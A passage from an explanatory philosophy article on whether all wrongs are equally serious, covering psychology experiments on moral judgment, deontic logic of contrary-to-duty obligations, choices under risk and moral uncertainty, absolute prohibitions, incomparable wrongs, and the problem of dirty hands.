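In another experiment, 787 people compared cases with one victim to cases with three, for 12 kinds of wrongdoing. Asking who deserved less punishment instead of more raised the share of "equal" answers by 25 percentage points for school shootings, but made almost no difference for teachers who fed children something they were allergic to. A separate group had rated how bad a person would be if he were unconcerned about each kind of wrongdoing. These ratings predicted the size of the effect better than ratings of how harmful or intentional the acts were, though 12 kinds of wrongdoing are few for such a comparison.

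The most direct evidence concerns what observers think of people who draw such distinctions. Geiser and colleagues asked 785 people to imagine someone discussing two celebrities, one accused of sexually assaulting four women and the other accused of assaulting 30 women and girls. The observers then rated how moral the speaker was, from 1 to 7:

| What the speaker said | Average rating |
|---|---|
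| The worse offender deserves much more punishment | 5.51 |
| The worse offender does not deserve any more | 3.58 |
| The lesser offender deserves much less punishment | 4.42 |
| The lesser offender does not deserve any less | 5.16 |

The first and third statements mean the same thing about the two celebrities, but the observers thought better of a speaker who phrased it with "more". When the question was about "less", a speaker made a better impression by denying an obvious difference.

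Geiser and colleagues also take seriously a simpler explanation, that it may just be odd to call something "less bad" when it is very bad, as it would be odd to call one of two billionaires "less rich". If so, the effect has more to do with conversation than with morality. The drunk-driver experiment counts somewhat against this explanation, because the same wording had little effect on predictions about a court.

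On either explanation, the effect could distort judgments about the lesser evil. Defending the bank clerk who handed over the customer's savings means saying that what he did was less bad than what the clerk who handed over the address did. People are reluctant to make this kind of statement. They might agree more easily that handing over the address was worse, even though that means the same thing.

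### Harm and impurity

People also pay less attention to the size of a wrong when it seems impure than when it seems harmful. Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, compared the two kinds of wrong in three studies with 426 Americans. They wrote a milder and a more extreme version of each act, using the same amounts for harmful and impure acts. For example, they paired punching one person or 20 people with inappropriately touching one corpse or 20 corpses. Participants rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100.

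In the first study, with 177 people, a larger amount raised the average rating by 14.6 points for harmful acts but only 4.2 points for impure ones. In the second, 81 people rated both the smaller and larger versions of every act, and the increases were 12.0 points for harmful acts and 2.9 for impure ones. The third study, with 168 people, used mostly very small amounts. One harmful act was pricking a colleague with a knife to draw a drop or a teaspoon of blood, and the matching impure act was pouring a drop or a teaspoon of sterile urine into a colleague's drink. The increases in this study were 9.4 points for harmful acts and 4.4 for impure ones.

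Rottman and Young explain the results with their *mere-trace hypothesis*, which says that when people judge impurity, they care mainly about whether there is any at all, and much less about how much. People think about contamination in a similar way. They dislike the idea of wearing a sweater that once belonged to an unsavoury person, even after a thorough wash.

This resembles Cicero's image of crossing a line, where going further adds nothing to the fault. Judgments of impurity may come closer to the Stoic doctrine than any other ordinary moral judgments, but in all three studies participants still judged an impure act somewhat worse when it involved the larger amount.

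People may also be right to treat harm and impurity differently. A man who punches 20 people injures all of them, while touching 20 corpses injures nobody in that way. Rottman and Young matched the amounts and checked that the two groups of acts seemed about equally wrong overall, but the same increase in amount need not matter equally in both.

In other cases, insensitivity to amount is clearly a mistake. Rottman and Young compare it to the "one-drop rule" of the American South, under which one distant African ancestor was enough to destroy a person's supposed racial purity. They don't know exactly what causes the insensitivity. Their pilot data were evidence against two obvious explanations, that people are really judging character and that impure acts arouse stronger emotions.

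### Praise and blame

The amount of good or harm someone does may also affect praise more than blame. In *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, Tan, Anderson and Basu ran four experiments with 1,617 people. In one, 199 people read about Jackie and Kris. Half read that Jackie had given $350 to charity over the past year and Kris had given $250. The others read that the two had stolen these amounts from their companies. Participants then compared Jackie and Kris on a scale from 1 (equally praiseworthy or blameworthy) to 7 (Jackie much more so).

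The average was 2.94 for the donors but only 1.88 for the thieves. Jackie's extra $100 also made more difference to how good a person she seemed as a donor (2.46) than to how bad a person she seemed as a thief (1.73). The other experiments gave similar results:

| What the people or companies did | Participants | Difference in praise | Difference in blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered or gave food and money; vandalized or stole | 210 | 3.33 | 2.65 |
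| Spent 200 or 100 hours cleaning walls; spent them vandalizing walls | 602 | 3.71 | 2.77 |
| Rescued 700 or 400 animals; killed them in product tests | 605 | 3.49 | 3.00 |

Tan and colleagues suggest that bad acts provoke more emotion, which makes people less sensitive to amounts. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw cute photographs of pandas offered about as much to save one panda as four, while people who saw dots instead offered much more to save four.

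Their own evidence for this explanation is modest. In the graffiti experiment, people rated from 1 to 7 how emotionally they had approached the questions. The average was 2.38 for those who judged vandals and 1.87 for those who judged cleaners, so both groups thought they had been fairly unemotional. Tan and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational. In the animal experiment, the gap between praise and blame seemed to be larger among people who cared more about animal welfare, but the result was statistically marginal.

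Hurka's mixed view, which gives extra weight to crossing the line into wrongdoing, suggests another explanation. If people think this way about stealing, they may blame Jackie mostly for stealing at all, and only a little more for stealing another $100. Giving to charity crosses no such line, so people may judge it mostly by the amount given.

Some earlier studies found the opposite pattern. In one, people thought no better of someone who gave $20 than of someone who gave $10, although they thought worse of someone who gave nothing. Participants in those studies usually judged one person at a time, whereas Tan and colleagues asked for direct comparisons. This difference may explain the conflict, but Tan and colleagues think it needs more systematic study.

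### What a rating means

Any experiment that asks people to rate wrongs on a scale faces a more general problem. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) compares such ratings to calling a dog big. A dog may be big for a pet but not for a mammal, and "extremely immoral" may likewise mean one thing among pranks and another among war crimes.

The paper reports nine experiments in which this problem led people to rate a humiliating prank as no less immoral than a war crime involving murder, and sometimes as more immoral. When different people rate the two acts, those rating the prank may compare it with other pranks, while those rating the war crime may compare it with other atrocities. The ratings therefore don't show that anyone thinks the prank is as bad as the war crime, or worse.

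The strange result disappeared when the experimenters used *magnitude estimation*, in which people judge each act against an explicit benchmark. For example, if they are told that a certain theft counts as 10, they might give 30 to an act that seems three times as bad. The method also led to nearly the opposite conclusion from that of a recent study of *moral luck*, the way judgments of a person depend on results that person does not control.

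The problem affects the other findings to different degrees. Robinson and Kurzban's participants ranked crimes directly, so they did not need a scale, and neither did the people who said which of two crimes was more or less wrong. But in the first experiment on Weinstein and Louis CK, people may have changed what they meant by a given number after reading about the second man.

The ratings of harm and impurity are harder to compare. In two of the three studies, different people rated the milder and more extreme versions of an act. However, everyone rated a mixture of harmful and impure acts, along with a test question about destroying the entire planet, which gave them some common points of comparison. In the third study, the same people rated both versions, and the pattern was the same. Even so, 5 points could still mean more for one kind of act than for the other.

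The comparison between praise and blame is the hardest to interpret. Everyone compared two people directly, but those who judged donors and those who judged thieves may have understood "much more" differently. Blame extends to acts as bad as mass murder, so stealing an extra $100 may seem tiny by comparison. Donating an extra $100 may seem larger if people compare it with ordinary kindness. Fixed benchmarks for praise and blame would help, but someone would still have to decide how much praise corresponds to a given amount of blame.

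### Can experiments refute the flat view?

The Stoics knew that most people disagreed with them, so a survey confirming this would not have troubled them. Nearly everyone can agree and still be wrong, just as people who look at the same optical illusion usually misperceive it in the same way.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people agree about crimes because shared intuitions about wrongdoing evolved to help our ancestors live in groups. A Stoic might say that such intuitions would have been useful whether or not they were true, but that is not a reason to think they are false. Evolution also shaped our ability to judge distances, and those judgments are usually accurate enough for us to catch a ball.

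The experiments are more useful for deciding which intuitions to trust. People often refuse to call one crime less bad than another, but they refuse less often when asked which crime is worse. An answer to either question settles the other, so at least some of the refusals must be mistaken or insincere. If Geiser and colleagues are right, many of the refusals occur because people don't want to seem lenient, and those refusals are no evidence for the flat view.

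Defenders of the graded view should also be careful. If asking which of two crimes is worse encourages people to look for a difference, they may exaggerate some differences and report others that don't exist. Such errors matter much more for close comparisons, such as Hurka's judgment about killing one person to save two or to save five, than for comparing a missed lunch with a murder. But the Stoics thought that people were mistaken even about pairs like the lunch and the murder, and answering them requires an argument about what makes acts wrong.

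## Why options that are all bad still need a ranking

People who have done wrong, or are about to, still have to decide what to do next, and advice to them makes sense only if some of the bad options are worse than others. A man who has missed lunch with a friend can apologize or pretend he never agreed to come. A burglar who finds the owner at home can run away or attack her. When logicians tried to state the rules for reasoning about duty, they found it hard to do without a ranking of bad options.

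### Acceptable and unacceptable worlds

*Deontic logic* is the branch of logic about obligation, permission and prohibition. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains that the system sorts these worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and assumes that at least one is acceptable. Something is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, permitted if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none.

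This works well enough for people who do what they ought to do. But the system classes both a world where someone steals an apple and a world where someone kills his partner as unacceptable, without ranking one as better than the other.

That is a problem for *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which apply once someone has broken another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples. If you have hurt your friend, you should apologize, and if you return your library books late, you must pay a fine. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot express such obligations properly. His example has four sentences:

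1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. Let O mean "it ought to be that", *g* that Jones goes, and *t* that he tells his neighbours. The obvious translation is O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t*, and ¬*g*. The first two formulas imply that he ought to tell them, because he goes in every acceptable world and tells them whenever he goes. The last two imply that he ought not to tell them. No world can satisfy both obligations, so the translation makes a consistent story contradictory.

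If we instead translate the third sentence as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it becomes trivially true, because Jones goes in every acceptable world. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if Jones stays at home, he burns his neighbours' house down. Translating the second sentence as *g* → O*t* is no better, because it would then follow from the mere fact that Jones does not go. In this logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false.

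James Forrester published a more disturbing case in 1984, and *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) works through it step by step. Smith should not kill Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently. Smith does kill Jones, so it seems to follow that he ought to kill him gently. That would mean he kills Jones gently in every acceptable world. Killing gently is still killing, so he kills Jones in every acceptable world, and it follows that he ought to kill him.

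Some philosophers block the argument by rejecting one of its steps. Lou Goble denies that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks "should" applies only to the manner of the killing. On his reading, there is a killing, and it ought to be gentle, but it does not follow that there ought to be a killing. Both replies avoid the contradiction, but neither explains why a gentle killing is preferable to a brutal one, since both kinds of killing occur only in unacceptable worlds.

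### Arranging the worlds from better to worse

In 1969, Bengt Hansson proposed a more informative solution, which is to rank the worlds from better to worse. O(*q* | *p*) means that, given *p*, it ought to be that *q*, and it is true if *q* holds in all the best of the worlds where *p* holds. An ordinary obligation, which has no condition, is whatever holds in all the best worlds.

In Forrester's case, the best worlds are those in which Smith does not kill Jones, the next best are those in which he kills him gently, and the worst are those in which he kills him brutally. Smith ought not to kill Jones, because he does not kill him in the best worlds. But given that he kills him, he ought to do it gently, because he does it gently in the best of the worlds that contain the killing. The two claims concern different groups of worlds, so they do not conflict. Chisholm's case works the same way.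 The best worlds are those in which Jones goes to his neighbours and tells them to expect him, but if he stays at home, it is better that he does not tell them this.

This solution works only if some unacceptable worlds are better than others. If they were all equally bad, the best worlds in which Smith kills Jones would be all the worlds in which he kills him, including the brutal ones, so he would have no duty to kill him gently. More generally, the only things that ought to happen after a wrong would be things that were bound to happen anyway, so someone who had hurt a friend would have no obligation to apologize.

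The logic ranks whole worlds rather than wrongs, so it does not refute the flat view. A Stoic could rank worlds by how much pain they contain and still say that all killings are equally wrong. He could also say that someone who fails to apologize commits a second wrong. But he does need some ranking of worlds, because dividing acts into permitted and forbidden does not provide one.

On Hansson's approach, we can no longer infer that Smith ought to kill Jones gently from the fact that he will kill Jones and the obligation to be gentle if he does. This is welcome in one way because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if Smith can still avoid killing Jones, he can also avoid killing him gently, and he seems equally obliged to avoid both. But it is hard to see the point of a conditional obligation if we can never draw the conclusion when the condition is true.

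A common answer is that we can draw the conclusion once the condition is settled. Suppose you promise to help a friend on Friday. Until Friday is over, you ought to keep the promise, even if you are not going to. Once it is too late to keep it, you ought to apologize. Similarly, if Smith has already given Jones a poison that has no antidote, the killing is settled, and Smith ought to give Jones something for the pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an odd result of ignoring the timing: in standard deontic logic, you ought both to keep your promise and to apologize for not keeping it.

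Smith should not kill Jones, so he should not kill him gently, but it does not follow that if he does kill him, he should not do it gently. Van der Torre and Tan diagnose the mistake as deriving an obligation for a bad situation from the obligation that someone breaks by getting into it. Their logic blocks the inference by restricting the order in which we may apply certain rules. The ordering of worlds shows why the inference fails, since what is true in the best worlds overall may not be true in the best worlds in which Smith kills Jones.

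### What Rönnedal proved

Rönnedal applies a logic of this kind to the Stoic doctrine, which in Cicero's version says both that wrongs are equal and that right actions are equal. He defines "better" and "as good as" for two possible acts, A and B, by looking at the best worlds that contain at least one of them. If all these worlds contain A and none contains B, A is better. If some contain A and some contain B, the two are equally good.

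Let F mean "forbidden" and P "permitted". Rönnedal proves two theorems:

- (FA ∧ FB) → (¬A = ¬B): if A and B are both forbidden, not doing A is as good as not doing B.
- (PA ∧ PB) → (A = B): if A and B are both permitted, A is as good as B.

According to the first theorem, not stealing an apple is as good as not killing your partner. If both acts are forbidden, the best worlds contain neither. So in all the best worlds where you avoid at least one of the acts, you avoid both, and neither omission is better than the other. Similarly, a flawless concert has no wrong notes and no collapsing stage, but a wrong note is still much better than a collapsing stage. Rönnedal stresses that the theorem does not mean that theft and killing deserve equal blame, or that it wouldn't matter which you did if you had to do one.

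What the Stoics wanted to say was that if A and B are both forbidden, A is as *bad* as B. Rönnedal shows that this is not provable by describing just two worlds:

| World | You steal an apple (A) | You kill your partner (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Better world | No | No |
| Worse world | Yes | No |

Both acts are forbidden, because neither happens in the better world. The worse world is the only one where either act happens, and it contains the theft but not the killing. So by Rönnedal's definition, the theft is better than the killing.

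The theft still comes out better if we add a third world, worse than the other two, in which you kill your partner and steal nothing. Its ranking therefore doesn't depend on the killing being absent from the first two worlds. If we instead make the third world exactly as good as the world with the theft, the two acts are equally bad. The logic is compatible with both the graded view and the flat view, so we have to choose between them for moral reasons.

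Rönnedal admits that the unprovable claim is probably closer to what the Stoics meant. The claim he does prove, about permitted acts, makes morality very demanding. If giving 10 percent of your income to charity is better than giving 5, then giving only 5 is not permitted. Rönnedal is willing to accept this, but others may prefer to drop his assumption that an act is permitted only if it happens in one of the best worlds.

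A further theorem concerns people who have to choose between two evils. Let □ mean "it is necessary that":

- (□(A ∨ B) ∧ FB) → OA: if you must do A or B, and B is forbidden, you ought to do A.

If you must either steal or kill, and killing is forbidden, you ought to steal. You do one or the other in every world, and you don't kill in any of the best worlds, so you steal in all the best ones. In this logic, the theft is therefore not forbidden, although some philosophers think the best available act can still be wrong.

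By the same logic, if you must steal or kill, and stealing is forbidden, you ought to kill. So the theorem is not by itself a reason to prefer stealing. To know which act is forbidden, we first have to decide which worlds are better. If the best worlds with a theft were exactly as good as the best worlds with a killing, neither act would be forbidden.

### Three treatments

The choice between stealing and killing is easy partly because you know what each option involves. Risk makes the problems with counting all wrongs equally clearer. The doctor from earlier can prescribe a safe partial cure or gamble on one of two drugs, one a complete cure and the other a poison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes Frank Jackson's original version, in which the doctor, Jill, is treating John for only a minor skin complaint.

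Suppose any treatment except the complete cure is wrong, and Jill tries to do as little wrong as possible while counting every wrong as 1. Giving the safe drug is certain to be wrong, so its expected score is 1. Giving either of the others has a 50% chance of being wrong, so its expected score is 0.5. By this scoring, Jill should risk John's life to cure his rash.

The encyclopedia instead gives the complete cure a value of 100, the partial cure 90 and John's death −100. The gamble's expected value is then 0 (half of 100 plus half of −100), while the safe drug's value is 90.

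| Treatment | Expected wrongs, each counted as 1 | Expected value, with death weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 1 | 90 |
| Either of the other drugs | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the partial cure is worse than the complete cure by *s*, and death is worse than the complete cure by *d*. The safe drug is better whenever *d*/2 is greater than *s*, so Jill doesn't need exact numbers. She needs to know only that killing John is more than twice as bad as leaving him with some of his rash.

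Counting every wrong as 1 gives an even stranger result if there are a hundred unmarked drugs, one of which cures while the rest kill. A drug picked at random then has an expected score of 0.99, slightly better than the safe drug's 1. This implies that Jill should take a 99 percent chance of killing John.

A defender of the flat view can reasonably reply that whether an act is wrong may depend on Jill's evidence and not on facts she cannot know. In that case, prescribing the safe drug is right, gambling is wrong, and Jill does not have to compare wrongs. The Stoics could easily say this, since they identified wrongdoing with a failure of reason. But the evidence favours the safe drug only because death is much worse than a rash. The flat view allows that comparison, which is between losses rather than wrongs. So its defender has to rank outcomes to give Jill the right advice.

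Supporters of the graded view can't just tell people to minimize the expected seriousness of their wrongs either. *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* notes Seth Lazar's objection that this rule gives the wrong results when an act is permitted but not required. Suppose someone attacks you, and there is a small chance that he is blameless because he has mistaken you for a murderer. If it would be wrong to kill a blameless attacker, killing him in self-defense risks a serious wrong, while letting him kill you does not. The rule would then require you to let him kill you.

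### Uncertainty about morality itself

Jill knows what matters morally, but not which drug is which. People can also be unsure which moral view is true. Sepielli, in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, presumes that what is right depends, in some sense, on how probable the various moral views are.

One simple rule, called My Favorite Option, is to do whatever is most likely to be permissible. This counts every wrong as 1, and it fails for the same reason as before. Suppose you can give someone a slight benefit by doing enormous harm to some animals, and you think there is a 49 percent chance that these animals matter morally. Harming them would be an atrocity if they matter, and withholding the benefit would be a trivial wrong if they don't. If both wrongs count as 1, the expected wrongness is 0.49 for harming the animals and 0.51 for leaving them alone, so under this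 rule you should harm them. If the atrocity counts as 100 and the trivial wrong as 1, the figures are 49 and 0.51, so you should leave them alone.

The two numbers are hard to compare because they come from different moral views. It is not clear what would make an atrocity on one view a hundred times as bad as a trivial wrong on another. Some theories do not provide numbers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kantians, for example, do not say that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Some philosophers also deny that what people ought to do depends on their moral beliefs. Brian Weatherson argues that a good person cares about things like other people's welfare, not about doing the right thing whatever it turns out to be.

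If moral uncertainty matters, even someone who mostly believes the flat view arguably has a reason to choose the lesser evil. Suppose one of the two bank clerks has decided not to refuse the gang. He is 90 percent sure that all wrongs are equal, and he knows that handing over either the savings or the address would be wrong. If the flat view is true, the two options are equally serious. If the graded view is true, handing over the address is much more serious. His 10 percent doubt therefore gives him a reason to hand over the savings instead of the address, and the flat view gives him no reason to do the opposite. He can reach this conclusion without comparing how serious wrongs are across the two views.

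### Prohibitions that nothing outweighs

Some philosophers think we should never weigh certain acts against anything. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Suppose a judge could convict an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill fifty people. On Anscombe's view, the judge must not convict him, even though the conviction would cause much less harm than the riot.

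Such prohibitions are attractive because, if enough lives can outweigh anything, a ruthless enough person can make any act obligatory by threatening something worse. A judge who will never convict the innocent cannot be made an accomplice this way.

Someone who accepts absolute prohibitions still ranks options. Anscombe's view ranks convicting an innocent person below every option that avoids it, however much harm the alternative allows. A prohibition gives no guidance when every option breaks it. If a man can only choose between killing one innocent person and killing two, a ban on killing the innocent counts equally against both options.

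Risk creates a further problem, because people can rarely be certain whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Huemer considers three policies. The first forbids any act that has the slightest chance of being of that kind. Courts could then never punish anyone, because they can't be absolutely certain that a defendant is guilty. The second forbids an act only when it is certain to be of that kind, so the prohibition would almost never apply. The third sets a threshold and forbids an act absolutely only when the probability that it is of that kind is above the threshold.

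Jackson and Michael Smith objected to thresholds with a case about two skiers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. The only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. You believe you should shoot a skier who is trying to kill people but must never shoot one who doesn't know he is endangering anyone.

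Suppose it is forbidden to kill when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10 percent, and each of two skiers has an independent 6 percent chance of being innocent. Either shot is permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 percent, so it is forbidden to shoot both. If we instead judge each shot separately, shooting both is permissible. But if you had only one bullet and could kill both skiers with it, that single act would be above the threshold and therefore forbidden, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

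Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggest applying the threshold separately to each person whose rights are at risk. Each skier's chance of being innocent is only 6 percent, so you may shoot both. But several small risks to the *same* person can add up to more than the threshold. Huemer also objects that, under this policy, imposing many risks just below the threshold is better than imposing one just above it. With a threshold of 10 percent, it would be better to expose a hundred people to a 9 percent chance of a wrongful death than one person to an 11 percent chance, although nine of the hundred would die on average.

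Another approach is to cap the total value of saving lives. Suppose that total can never exceed 100 units, however many lives we save, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives can then justify a killing that is certain to be of an innocent person, but enough lives can justify a risk of up to almost 10 percent. This approach doesn't have to forbid every risk, but the weights it assigns to killing and saving can have strange results. If the people who are already safe bring the total to 99 units, saving more people adds at most one unit, so even a million more lives could not justify more than a 0.1 percent risk of killing an innocent person.

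### Neither worse nor equal

Another objection to ranking is that some wrongs cannot be compared. Suppose someone must either reveal a secret that could humiliate an old friend or help his employer cheat the tax office out of £5,000. After careful thought, he may find that neither seems worse. That would not show that they are equally bad.

The *small-improvement test* helps to tell the difference. Suppose the fraud would be for only £4,950. This makes it slightly less serious than before. If it had been exactly as serious as revealing the secret, it should now be less serious than revealing the secret, just as removing a grain of sand from one side of a balanced scale makes the other side heavier. But most people would still say that neither wrong is worse. If they are right, the two were never equal. In general:

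1. The smaller fraud is less serious than the larger one.
2. If the larger fraud and the betrayal were equally serious, the smaller fraud would be less serious than the betrayal.
3. The smaller fraud is not less serious than the betrayal.
4. Therefore the larger fraud and the betrayal were not equally serious.

If someone is choosing which of two equally rich strangers to steal £100 from, neither theft seems worse. But if one theft were for only £90, it would clearly be the lesser wrong, so the original two thefts pass the test for being equal.

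The test is not conclusive. Perhaps one of the two options is slightly worse, but the person choosing cannot tell which, and a difference of £50 is too small to make it clear. The third premise would then be unjustified. A defender of the flat view would reject the first premise and say that both frauds are equally serious. So the test does not refute the flat view, but it shows that "neither is worse" is weak evidence for it, since that description also fits incomparable wrongs.

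If the betrayal and the £5,000 fraud are incomparable, the man may choose either. But the ranking still rules out a £50,000 fraud, if that is also an option, because the £5,000 fraud is plainly better. He can follow the rule of never choosing an option when a better one is available.

Under this rule, adding a third option can make one of two permissible options impermissible while the other stays permissible. Suppose the £4,950 fraud becomes available as well as the £5,000 fraud and the betrayal. The £5,000 fraud is then ruled out, because the smaller fraud is better, but the betrayal is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that incomparability typically violates *expansion consistency*, the principle that if two options are both permissible, adding another option must leave both permissible or make both impermissible.

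The rule can also lead someone to a worse choice if he applies it one step at a time. He might plan the £4,950 fraud, switch to the betrayal because it is no worse, and then switch to the £5,000 fraud because that is no worse than the betrayal. The £5,000 fraud is clearly worse than his original plan. To avoid this, he has to remember the options he has already given up, but he does not have to decide what size of fraud would be as serious as the betrayal.

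### How much of a ranking a choice requires

People who know what each option involves need only rank the options they have. Howard-Snyder's advice to her sons about parties ranks three ways to spend an evening, and it would be just as useful to them if nobody could say whether drunk driving is worse than perjury. Even gaps in the ranking are harmless as long as it rules out the options that are clearly worse.

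Choosing under risk also requires some idea of how much worse one outcome is than another, though a rough estimate is often enough. Jill could prescribe the same drug whether she thinks killing John is twenty or twenty thousand times as bad as leaving him with a rash.

Many such choices, if consistent with one another, may commit us to a single scale for all wrongs. Decision theorists have proved a similar result. If the facts about what is permissible meet certain conditions, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected value. But incomparable wrongs violate one of the usual conditions, expansion consistency. So anyone who thinks some wrongs are incomparable has a reason to reject a single scale, and can still act sensibly without one.

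The ranking does not always have to be a ranking of *wrongs*. To advise Jill, it was enough to rank losses, which a defender of the flat view can do. But sometimes the losses are the same. Suppose a runaway cart is rolling towards a stranger. A man could stop it by jamming his expensive coat under a wheel, but he refuses. He could also steer it into a second stranger, who would otherwise be in no danger. One person dies whether he does nothing or steers the cart. Doing nothing would be wrong because he could so easily save the first stranger, and steering the cart into the second would also be wrong.

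Many people would say that if the man will not give up his coat, he should at least not kill anyone. A ranking of losses cannot explain this contrary-to-duty obligation. The most natural explanation is that killing is a more serious wrong than letting someone die. Consequentialists who count only the deaths will not accept this, because they rank the two options equally. A Stoic could say that killing breaks an additional duty, but he would then have to count duties, which raises its own difficulties. Those who think the man has a reason to leave the second stranger alone can explain it more simply with the graded view.

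## Whether choosing the lesser harm is itself wrong

Even when people can tell which of their options is the least bad, they may wonder whether they would do wrong by choosing it. The answer depends partly on why they have only bad options, or whether they really do. Suppose two people have swallowed poison, and someone gives one of them an antidote while the other dies. This could happen in at least three ways:

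- *Circumstances force the choice.* A doctor finds two poisoned strangers and has only one dose.
- *The person's own earlier wrong forces the choice.* A man poisons two dinner guests for their money, regrets it, and finds that he has only one dose.
- *Nothing forces the choice.* A doctor has two doses but keeps one back because she dislikes the second patient.

All three give one dose and save one life. The doctor with a single dose seems to do nothing wrong, but the doctor with two doses plainly does. Saving one patient is better than saving neither, but that doesn't justify letting the other die when there is a dose for each. The poisoner is right to use his only dose, and keeping it would be a further wrong, but he has still murdered the guest who dies.

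The bank clerk who gave a gang a customer's savings instead of the customer's address is more like the doctor with two doses, because he could and should have given them neither. So arguments about people who had no better option don't show that he did nothing wrong.

Some people would say the poisoner ought to save both guests, although he can't. *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible* (Lane, 2025) describes experiments by Chituc and colleagues about people who couldn't do something they were supposed to do, such as meet a friend on time. In one experiment, the person was to blame for being unable to keep a promise, and 60 percent of participants said he still ought to keep it. Participants tended not to say this when the inability was outside the person's control. One explanation is that people say "ought" when they mean someone is to blame. The poisoner is to blame for both poisonings,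 but this does not make it wrong to give his only dose to one guest.

Mary Shelley's Dr Frankenstein also creates his own dilemma. He makes a living creature, owes it some chance of happiness, and promises to make it a companion, but breaks the promise because he fears what the creatures would do to humanity. Conklin (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Moral Appraisal*, thinks Frankenstein is justified in breaking it but calls his misery self-inflicted. Frankenstein may have been right to refuse the creature a companion and still be responsible for putting himself in a position where he had to let someone down.

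### Can the best available act be wrong?

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. A common argument that she does no wrong by saving one of them is:

1. If Sophie ought to save her son and ought to save her daughter, she ought to save both.
2. If someone ought to do something, they can do it.
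3. Sophie cannot save both children.
4. Therefore it is not true both that she ought to save her son and that she ought to save her daughter.

Sophie ought to save one child or the other, and she does. Todd Weber objects that the second premise restates the conclusion that nobody can be trapped into doing wrong. Lane doubts this, but his case doesn't depend on that premise. He argues that an act that is right all things considered can't also be wrong, just as nothing can be both entirely red and entirely blue. He thinks we should trust this principle because something so abstract is unlikely to come from self-interest, emotion or upbringing. He also argues that how well people act morally can't depend on things outside their control. If Sophie did wrong whatever she chose, the guard would have been able to make her a wrongdoer.

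Part of this dispute is about the word "wrong". Here, a wrong is an act that morality forbids all things considered, so an act that morality requires is not wrong. People who say that the best available act can be wrong usually mean that it breaks a moral requirement that still applies. But the dispute isn't only verbal. Lane points out that if Sophie did wrong, other people might be entitled to blame her.

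The answer also affects how plausible it is that all wrongs are equally serious. If Sophie does nothing wrong by saving one child, the flat view still allows that letting both die would be wrong. But if saving one child is also wrong, the flat view implies that it is as serious as letting both die. Defenders of the flat view therefore have a strong reason to deny that the best available act can be wrong. Rönnedal's logic supports this denial, since it implies that if someone must do one of two things and one is forbidden, the other is obligatory.

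### Agamemnon and dirty hands

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people can do wrong even when they choose rightly. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis so that his ships could sail to Troy. Williams thought that, even if this was the better choice, only a "glib moralist" would call Agamemnon irrational for lying awake at night.

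Lane explains Williams's argument with an example about the weather. If I believe that it will be sunny all day tomorrow and also that there will be a thunderstorm, I have to give up one belief. But if I want sunshine for the beach and also want a storm to watch from my patio, I can decide which I want more and still want the other. Williams thought that moral requirements are more like desires than beliefs. When two of them conflict, the one we don't act on still applies.

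The comparison with desires explains why Agamemnon shouldn't stop caring about his duty to his daughter. But if I go to the beach and miss the storm, I have only lost something I wanted. So the comparison doesn't show that Agamemnon did something wrong, as opposed to losing something very valuable.

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, describes a politician who has come to power by promising to end a colonial war. Bombs that rebels have hidden in apartment buildings will go off within a day, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician orders his officers to torture the man, although he believes that torture is always wrong. Walzer thinks the politician does the right thing but is still guilty of a moral crime, and calls this having dirty hands.

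*Problems of Dirty Hands as a Species of Moral Conflicts* limits the term "dirty hands" to conflicts of duties that involve the prospect of evil conduct. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital does not get dirty hands. Some consequentialists think that nobody gets dirty hands by doing what is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, they refuse to call the necessary means evil, while those who believe in dirty hands insist on calling them evil.

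Walzer considers the utilitarian view that moral rules are only guidelines, which we can break with a clear conscience when doing so does more good. He replies that people who break important rules for good reasons don't act as if the rules no longer applied. They often excuse what they did, which means admitting a fault, as well as justifying it, which means denying one. When Hamlet says "I must be cruel only to be kind", he claims to be doing good but admits he is being cruel.

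A utilitarian can answer that guilt about breaking rules is useful because it leads people to break them less often. Walzer thinks this explanation defeats itself, because someone who believes that guilt is merely useful, and that he has done nothing wrong, is unlikely to go on feeling guilty.

Walzer tries to separate real guilt from mere guilty feelings with the example of a firing squad. Some of the men get blank cartridges, and nobody knows who has a real one. If the men believe the execution is right, the uncertainty may reasonably comfort them. But suppose one of them thinks the prisoner is innocent and takes part only because of some overriding political or moral reason. If the blanks comfort this man, he says, the man's belief in the prisoner's innocence can't be morally serious.

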